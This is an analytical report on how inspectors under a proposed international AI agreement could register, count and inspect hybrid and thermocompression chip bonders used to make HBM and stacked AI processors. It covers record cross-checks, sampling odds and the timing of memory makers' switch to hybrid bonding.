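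The supplier would open an entry in the register for every machine it ships, giving the serial number, model, buyer and delivery address. Order totals would not be enough, because inspectors would look for machines that customers had ordered and then cancelled. For a Kinex system, Applied Materials would list every bonder inside it.

The buyer would then declare the building, the room and the products that the machine will bond. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme for commercial arms exports, as a model for checking such claims. Its officials check sales before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. For a bonder, inspectors could confirm that the buyer has a plant able to use it, match its serial number before the machine leaves the supplier, and visit once it is running.

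On that visit, inspectors would read the serial number, photograph the machine, attach a tamper-evident seal and watch it bond a few dies. They would need to see it work because an owner could move the working parts elsewhere and leave the housing behind.

Owners would report any later move in advance. A resale would need matching reports from the seller and the new owner. A report of scrapping is the easiest to fake, so inspectors would want to watch the destruction of the bond head and the alignment optics, which could otherwise be used in an unregistered machine.

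| Record | Who would hold it | What the holder would want kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, shipments and serial numbers | Supplier | Customers' names, prices and future deliveries |
| Declared location and use | Owner | Production capacity and product plans |
| Inspection reports and seals | The agreement's technical body | Layout of the plant and its other equipment |
| Moves, resales and scrapping | Seller and buyer, with copies to the technical body | Plans to expand or close a line |
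| Service visits and spare parts | Supplier and owner | Faults and running time |
| Production logs | Owner | Yield, speed and process settings |
| Customs declarations | Governments | Trading partners and prices |

### Checking the records against each other

Inspectors would start by counting the bonders. Suppose suppliers have shipped 215, and inspectors have confirmed 206 in place and watched owners scrap 4. Someone would then have to account for the other 5. They might be in transit, or an owner may have filed a form late, but the list of serial numbers would show which owners to ask.

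This count fails if a bonder maker leaves a machine off its list. Besi buys a large share of its components, subsystems and modules from other companies, and some key parts come from only one supplier or a small group. Inspectors could compare how many of these parts Besi bought with how many bonders it reported, after allowing for spares. The parts suppliers would have no obvious reason to help hide a machine, and some of them are in other countries.

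Service records would help to confirm where machines are. Besi sells spare parts and tooling for the machines it has delivered and also services them, with 13 sales and service offices in Europe, Asia and North America. On each service visit, someone who does not work for the owner sees where the machine is. If the records showed that Besi's engineers had repaired a bonder in one city while its owner had declared it in another, inspectors would know something was wrong.

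Parts orders can also reveal how an owner uses a machine. A bonder that is supposed to be idle should not need new parts. If the tool that picks up dies has to match their size, orders for it may also indicate what the plant is making. A plant that had declared only server processors would then have to explain an order for tools that fit memory dies.

But inspectors could lose this source. According to Bits&Chips' *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, the Dutch government reportedly still allows companies to service and repair chip-making equipment in China, while the US government does not. The Dutch controls mainly affect the equipment makers ASML and ASM. If a ban on servicing ever covered bonders, Besi's engineers would stop seeing the machines in China, and inspectors would lose a source of information independent of the owners. Owners might also train their own engineers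 to service the machines once they knew that Besi's engineers reported to inspectors.

Production logs are the best check on a declared machine, but they can be ambiguous. Suppose a plant says that one bonder places 192,000 dies a month on server processors (300 wafers with 640 dies each), but the machine's counter shows 220,000 placements. The extra 28,000 might be tests, repeats or the blank pieces of silicon that some stacked chips need. They would also be enough for the compute dies in 3,500 accelerators like AMD's MI455X. Inspectors would have to compare the log with the plant's wafer records and HBM deliveries to find out which explanation is right.

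Bank records would probably add less. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, but note that shell companies can evade these checks. A bonder costing about $4 million would also be easy to miss among a packaging plant's other purchases. SK hynix's planned plant in Indiana, for example, will cost about a thousand times as much.

People who work with the machines may be a better source. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, including for verifying claims about chip production. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might stop employees from contacting inspectors, so they suggest regular in-person interviews. They also cite the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. A similar reward could appeal to engineers who know about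 a hidden production line, but few would take the risk without a safe way to leave the country.

### What manufacturers would lose by sharing records

Suppliers and chipmakers already keep most of this information from the public. Besi tells investors how many companies have ordered hybrid bonders, but not which ones. Digital Today reports that Jonghun Kim of SK hynix said in April 2026 that hybrid bonding yields had improved meaningfully in two years, but competitors can learn very little from that. A company that guards its yield this closely will not want to give inspectors production logs from which they could calculate it.

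A sealed counter that recorded only the number of placements would hide the yield and process settings, but it would still reveal roughly how busy the plant was, which competitors would like to know. The register is sensitive for the same reason. If a memory maker took delivery of fifty bonders, anyone who could read the register would learn about its plans years before the product went on sale.

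The agreement's technical body could hold the full register and give governments only national totals and notices of discrepancies. But the draft by Scher and colleagues also supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, because the two sides do not trust each other. Both governments would want to see the underlying evidence, and both have chipmakers that could profit from it. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their proposal.

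Inspections of hybrid bonders may expose more secrets than inspections of TC bonders. Many hybrid bonders are in or near the world's most advanced logic plants, and inspectors might have to walk past other valuable equipment to reach them. Owners could cover that equipment and fix the route in advance, but inspectors then could not look behind the covers for a second bonder.

### How many machines to check

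Inspectors who cannot visit every machine could choose some at random. Suppose an owner or a state has removed *d* of the *N* registered machines from their declared places, and inspectors check *n*. Their chance of finding at least one machine missing is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain none of the missing machines. With two missing machines, it simplifies to (*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1).

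Besi's order total suggests that *N* is 215, although customers have not yet received all of those machines. If two are missing and inspectors check 50, the chance that neither missing machine is among the 50 is (165 × 164) / (215 × 214), or 59%, so the chance of noticing is 41%.

| Machines checked out of 215 | One missing | Two missing | Ten missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 41% | 93% |
| 100 | 47% | 72% | 99.8% |
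| 150 | 70% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 215 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling is a good way to detect a large diversion but a poor way to detect the loss of one or two machines. Inspectors would need 167 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing two missing machines, which is not many fewer than a full count would take.

Owners keep many of their machines together, which reduces the work of a full check. If all 215 machines were at 40 sites and each visit took two days, one team could check them all in 80 working days, plus travel. The number of sites is a guess, but an international agency could manage even twice as many.

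The same approach would be much harder with a large fleet. Nobody has published a total for TC bonders, but if there were 2,000, inspectors would have to check 1,553 of them to have a 95% chance of noticing that two were missing. If ten were missing, a sample of 50 would reveal it only 22% of the time, compared with 93% in the fleet of 215.

If inspectors checked every bonder once a year, one that disappeared the day after a visit could work for a year before anyone noticed. In that time it could stack the memory for perhaps 9,000 to 18,000 accelerators. Checking four random samples of 50 bonders, spread over the year, would give inspectors an 88% chance of detecting that two machines were missing, if both were gone all year. This takes nearly as many checks as a full count and gives less certainty, but it could reveal the loss months earlier. Inspectors would do best to combine a yearly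 count with surprise visits or cameras.

An owner with several sites could also try to show inspectors the same machine twice. Serial numbers and seals should prevent this if inspectors check them carefully, and visiting all of the owner's sites on the same day would make it harder still.

Sampling cannot find an undeclared machine, because inspectors draw their sample from the register. To find one, they would need shipping records, customs data, records of parts purchases or a whistleblower. If this evidence pointed to a particular building, they could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site they choose. Scher and colleagues also include challenge inspections among their measures.

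### The two kinds of bonder compared

| | D2W hybrid bonders | TC bonders |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Besi in confirmed volume production, with about eight others selling or developing machines | At least five |
| Machines in use | Roughly 150–200 from Besi | No total found; Hanmi alone planned capacity for 420 a year |
| Price | About $4.3 million from Besi, roughly half that from rivals | About $1.25 million, from an older estimate |
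| Cleanroom | ISO 3 or cleaner, though sealed systems may relax this | No class found, but microbumps tolerate small particles |
| Uses outside AI | Server and desktop processors, optical network parts | Other memory and logic, including some chips for phones, laptops and cars |
| Second-hand market | No data found; most machines are less than four years old | No data found |
| Dependence on the maker's engineers | No data found on how long machines run without them | High at SK hynix, where losing Hanmi's service could have stopped shipments within months or even weeks |

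The best argument for registering hybrid bonders is that there are few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once an agreement tracks all new AI chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. The same is true of bonders, and every machine shipped before registration begins makes that search harder. For D2W hybrid bonders, inspectors would have to trace fewer than 200 Besi machines and a small number from other companies. For TC bonders, they would have to reconstruct years of sales by at least five suppliers, and some of the older machines may have changed hands.

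The difference in suppliers is smaller than it looks in the table. Digital Today reports that Hanmi was effectively SK hynix's only TC bonder supplier until Hanwha Semitech recently entered, so one company's records would cover most of the machines at the largest HBM maker. Inspectors would also need records from ASMPT, which reported its highest-ever TC bonder revenue for 2025 and new orders in both logic and memory (ASMPT, 2026). If the suppliers cooperate, collecting records from five of them would be more work than collecting them from one, but the same kind of problem.

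More companies are also likely to supply hybrid bonders. TrendForce reports that Hanwha finished developing its second-generation D2W bonder in February 2026 and supplied one to SK hynix for evaluation in April. The register would cover new suppliers only if their governments let inspectors see the shipping records.

The higher price of hybrid bonders does little to make them easier to monitor. TrendForce reports that Besi's machine costs roughly twice as much as competing products, which implies a price of about $2 million for a rival's hybrid bonder. That is not much more than a TC bonder costs, and neither purchase would stand out in a large chipmaker's accounts.

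Hybrid bonding's need for a cleanroom and polishing equipment could help or hinder inspectors, depending on where a state puts the line. Adding them to a packaging plant might reveal the line. An ordinary chip plant already has both, so a state could add a few bonders there without putting up a new building or using noticeably more power, and satellite images would not show the change. Inspectors would have to get inside the plant and know which machine to look for.

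Hybrid bonders still have fewer uses outside AI than TC bonders. Besi describes TC bonding as one of the ways to attach chips to substrates, a type of assembly common in phones, tablets, laptops and cars. An undeclared TC bonder is therefore weak evidence of AI chip production. An undeclared D2W hybrid bonder is stronger evidence, but that evidence is getting weaker. In its 2025 results, Besi said hybrid bonding had found new uses in optical parts, custom chips and consumer products. If the consumer products sell well, many more companies will have an innocent reason to own a hybrid bonder.

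Hybrid bonders and the bonders used now have similar output at the speeds seen so far, so missing a single machine is a similar problem for monitoring either kind. But inspectors have a realistic chance of accounting for every machine only in the smaller fleet.

Wafer-to-wafer (W2W) hybrid bonders do not share this advantage. They are probably more numerous and belong mainly to sensor and flash makers. If the register had to cover them because memory makers or a hidden line used them, inspectors would face much the same difficulties as with TC bonders.

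## When would the inspectors' work shift from one kind of bonder to the other?

Inspectors would have to watch both kinds of bonder for years, because thermocompression (TC) bonders will keep working after memory makers adopt hybrid bonding. Hybrid bonders already matter for logic, and the adoption date mainly determines when they start to matter for memory.

An inspection body could plan for three possible timelines. Memory makers might introduce hybrid bonding in late HBM4E stacks around 2027–2028, wait for HBM5 around 2029–2030, or keep using microbumps into the 2030s.

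| HBM adopts hybrid bonding | Machines that make the newest HBM | Machines that make older HBM | What inspectors must cover for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late HBM4E (2027–2028) | Mostly TC bonders, with hybrid bonders for some stacks | TC bonders | All TC bonders, plus hybrid bonders at the first company to adopt them |
| HBM5 (2029–2030) | Increasingly hybrid bonders | TC bonders | Both kinds at every company that switches |
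| Not before the 2030s | TC bonders | TC bonders | All TC bonders |

HBM5 is the best date to plan for, though a later switch is more likely than an earlier one.

### If the switch starts with HBM4E

Samsung is the company most likely to switch this early. 서 reports in *삼성전자, 온양 가동 1년 앞당겼다…HBM '적층 전쟁'* that Samsung has given customers samples of hybrid-bonded HBM4 and wants to use the method commercially for part of HBM4E. It will start HBM4E with TC bonding and test until 2027 whether hybrid bonding works in volume production. 조 reports in *AI 거품론에도 HBM 공급 빠듯…삼성, 온양에 46조 투자 속도전* that Samsung plans to begin volume production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027. The first stacks will therefore almost certainly have microbumps.

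This would add little to the inspectors' work, because most of the new machines would be on one campus, at Pyeongtaek, where Samsung plans a line with about 50 hybrid bonders. Each bonder could stack memory for 9,000 to 18,000 accelerators a year. The whole line could therefore stack memory for 450,000 to 900,000 accelerators a year if it made nothing else, but Samsung also wants to use it for logic chips.

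The main difficulty would be that two kinds of machine made the same product. If inspectors compared Samsung's HBM4E sales only with the logs of its TC bonders, some of the stacks sold would have no matching record. Inspectors would also need the hybrid bonders' logs to tell whether those stacks came from ordinary production or an undeclared line.

### If the switch comes with HBM5

The head of research at SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, said in July 2026 that hybrid bonding tools would come into full use with HBM5 or later (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열*). SEMES is developing such a tool and would gain from an earlier switch, which makes its caution more believable. Counterpoint Research expects SK hynix to launch HBM5 in 2029–2030 and to use hybrid bonding more widely then, according to 서.

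This would give inspectors the most work, since hybrid bonders would make a growing share of new memory while TC bonders kept making HBM4 and HBM4E. Older generations sell for a long time. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the previous quarter, but HBM4 still made up only 60% of its HBM revenue, according to 조. SK hynix says it has effectively secured demand for its DRAM and HBM through 2029. Its microbump lines would have to supply most of that HBM.

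Some plants would probably contain both kinds of machine. Samsung broke ground in November 2026 on an HBM packaging plant at its Onyang campus, with about 31,000 square metres of cleanroom on three floors. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (2026) reports that the plant should open in June 2028, a year early, and that Samsung will install 40 trillion won of equipment in stages. 조 gives May 2029, which may be the original date or the start of volume production. Samsung could fill the first floor it equips with TC bonders and a later one with hybrid bonders. A declaration for the whole building would then be too vague, and inspectors would need one for each room.

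### If microbumps last into the 2030s

Equipment makers are still investing in TC bonders. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Hanmi showed a model for HBM4 in October 2026 and plans to launch its Wide TC Bonder in 2027. Hanwha Semitech's sales of chip equipment more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and 조's *한화세미텍, 신임 대표이사에 김진우 사업총괄* reports that the company wants a larger share of the TC bonder market and a place in hybrid bonding.

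Besi's investors have become less confident of an early switch. *BE Semiconductor Aktie*, a German article for investors, attributes a fall of about 56% in Besi's share price partly to reports that memory makers are keeping their proven method for now. The fall is weak evidence about when the switch will happen, because the price had risen very high and investors also feared a new competitor.

If the switch came that late, inspectors would learn almost nothing about HBM production from a register of die-to-wafer (D2W) hybrid bonders. They would have to rely on tracking TC bonders, whose numbers would keep growing, and on other checks such as records of memory wafers.

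Wafer-to-wafer (W2W) bonders could still spread through memory plants in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM* reports that Micron will introduce wafer bonding in its 1ε DRAM process. That process is two generations after the one Micron uses now, and the generation in between should enter volume production in the second half of 2027. Micron has not explained how it will use the bonding. If it needs W2W hybrid bonders for ordinary DRAM, finding one in a memory plant would give inspectors little reason to suspect a hidden HBM line.

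### Why the work grows before it shrinks

Memory makers will probably buy many more TC bonders before they switch to hybrid bonding. 조 reports that the industry expects Samsung's HBM supply to grow 52% a year for three years, to about 3.5 times its present level. If the switch comes with HBM5, microbump lines will have to provide most of that growth, and the TC fleet could be near its largest size just as hybrid bonders arrive in large numbers.

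The table below is an invented illustration, not a forecast. It starts with 2,000 TC bonders and 200 D2W hybrid bonders. Memory makers buy 300 TC bonders a year through 2029, then stop buying them and retire 200 a year. Chipmakers add 100 hybrid bonders a year through 2028, which is close to Besi's order rate in 2026. They add 300 a year from 2029, when HBM5 production begins. In 2034, inspectors decide that memory made with microbumps no longer matters.

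| End of year | TC bonders | D2W hybrid bonders | Machines inspectors must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
| 2027 | 2,300 | 300 | 2,600 |
| 2028 | 2,600 | 400 | 3,000 |
| 2029 | 2,900 | 700 | 3,600 |
| 2030 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| 2031 | 2,500 | 1,300 | 3,800 |
| 2032 | 2,300 | 1,600 | 3,900 |
| 2033 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 4,000 |
| 2034 | 1,900 | 2,200 | 2,200 |

With these numbers, the inspectors' work nearly doubles by 2033, even though the number of TC bonders starts to fall in 2030. The work falls only when they stop inspecting TC bonders, and by then there are as many hybrid bonders as there were bonders of both kinds in 2026. If hybrid bonders were added more slowly, inspectors would have fewer machines to cover after the switch than they started with, but their work would still grow for as long as new hybrid bonders outnumbered retired TC bonders.

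A memory maker that switches to hybrid bonding will have working TC bonders to sell, and buyers could include companies that inspectors have never visited. In the example, 200 machines a year leave the memory plants. If inspectors lost track of 1% of them, two machines would go missing each year, enough to stack memory for 48,000 to 96,000 accelerators annually before losses. Inspectors should have a record of the TC bonders before the switch begins.

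How long inspectors must keep watching TC bonders depends on the largest training run the agreement allows. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Under the lowest limit, 1,000 H100s could finish an illegal run in about a month, so old accelerators with microbump memory would matter for as long as they worked. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months at 40% of their peak speed. Those chips would need about 100 megawatts, ten times the level at which satellites reliably detect data centres. Inspectors could therefore stop watching TC bonders sooner under the highest limit, because they would have a better chance of finding the data centre.

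But the limit would probably fall. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an agreement would have to lower it as training methods improve. With each reduction, older memory would stay useful to a hidden project for longer. Under an agreement as strict as the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors may never be able to ignore working TC bonders.

### Logic does not have to wait

Inspectors could immediately use a register of D2W hybrid bonders for logic, since TSMC already needs these machines to make AMD's accelerators. They could compare the number of wafers each machine bonded with the number of stacked processors the plant declared. TSMC and Intel have most of the logic machines, so inspectors would deal with few owners.

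The register would become more valuable in 2028 if Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, stacks the processor dies in Feynman as planned. Nvidia would then also depend on hybrid bonders, regardless of what memory makers do. A state could still make an unstacked processor in secret, so the register would be more useful for checking declared plants than for finding hidden ones.

Registering the bonders used for logic chips would also help inspectors monitor memory production later. Samsung wants to make both logic chips and memory on its Pyeongtaek line, which suggests that owners may be able to move bonders from one product to the other. If inspectors had registered a machine when it was bonding processors, they would already know about it when its owner started using it to stack HBM.

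### Whether to register hybrid bonders now

The main reason to start early is that the fleet is small but growing quickly. If Besi kept adding customers and orders at its 2026 pace, inspectors who waited until the end of 2028 would have to trace about 410 machines at more than 35 companies, instead of 215 machines at 23 companies.

Late registration also leaves errors that inspectors may never correct. If they could not trace 1% of the machines ordered before the register opened, they would miss about two machines if it opened today and about four if it opened at the end of 2028. By then, an owner may have sold a machine or closed a plant, and the engineers who installed it may have left. If registration started now, each new machine would have a record from the day it left the factory.

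There are good arguments for waiting. Memory makers might never adopt D2W hybrid bonding for HBM, and the register would then cover only logic. The register would also burden companies that make server processors or optical parts but no AI chips. Their staff would have to file declarations and escort inspectors, and their production plans might leak.

A limited register would avoid much of this burden. Suppliers could report deliveries and serial numbers, which they already have, and owners could report where each machine is. Inspectors could wait to examine production logs until a plant started making AI processors or HBM. The Netherlands could require Besi to preserve its records even before an international agreement. Registering D2W bonders early seems worthwhile on those terms, because the register would have some use for logic even if memory never switched.

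Work on hybrid bonders should not draw inspectors away from TC bonders, which make nearly all HBM today. Inspectors may never trace all the old TC bonders, but suppliers could start reporting new ones at the same time as hybrid bonders. The number of unrecorded TC bonders would then stop growing.

W2W bonders are weaker candidates for early inspections because most of them make sensors and flash. At first, suppliers would only need to keep their delivery records, so that inspectors could trace the machines if a memory maker began using them for HBM.

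### Signs that would settle the date

Several events over the next few years should help inspectors decide how to divide their work.

| Sign | When to expect it | Points to a switch with HBM5 | Points to a later switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEDEC's height limit for HBM5 | 2027, if HBM5 ships with Feynman | A limit close to 775 microns | 900 microns or more |
| Samsung's order for Pyeongtaek | Late 2026 or 2027 | A firm order for about 50 bonders, partly for HBM | More delay, or an order for logic only |
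| Memory makers' orders from Besi | Quarterly results | Machines for production | Machines for development |
| First HBM5 samples | Perhaps a year before HBM5 goes on sale | Hybrid bonds | Microbumps |
| A second D2W supplier | From 2027 | Machines running in volume production at a memory maker | Machines still in customer tests |

The height limit is the most useful early sign of a switch because it will be public and will apply to all three memory makers. A high limit would make a switch less urgent but would not rule it out.

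If Samsung ordered 50 hybrid bonders from Besi, the order would be easy to notice, because Besi took orders for about 22 a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. But Samsung is also considering South Korean suppliers, according to Wang (2026), *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line*, and an order to SEMES might never become public.

CNA reports that Besi has customers who want machines for production in 2027, but it does not say whether they make memory, so their orders are not yet evidence of a switch in HBM.

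Samples may also differ from the product a company sells. Samsung supplied hybrid-bonded samples of HBM4 but kept microbumps in the version it sells. Inspectors should therefore also check finished HBM5 stacks. A laboratory can cut a stack open and look between the dies for the solder used in microbumps.

Memory makers will probably want a second supplier of hybrid bonders before they equip whole factories, but a second supplier would matter more for how many companies inspectors must cover than for predicting when their work will shift. 권 reports that Hanmi plans to show a prototype of its second-generation hybrid bonder by the end of 2026 and open its hybrid bonder factory in the first half of 2027. The factory's opening would be weak evidence of a shift until a customer used the machines in production.

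Samsung's equipment orders for Onyang may be more informative than any of its announcements, because the plant is only for HBM. To open it in June 2028, Samsung would probably have to choose the first bonders in 2027 or early 2028. If it chose TC bonders after JEDEC had set a limit of 900 microns or more, inspectors could put off most of their preparations for hybrid-bonded HBM and spend the money on tracing TC bonders.
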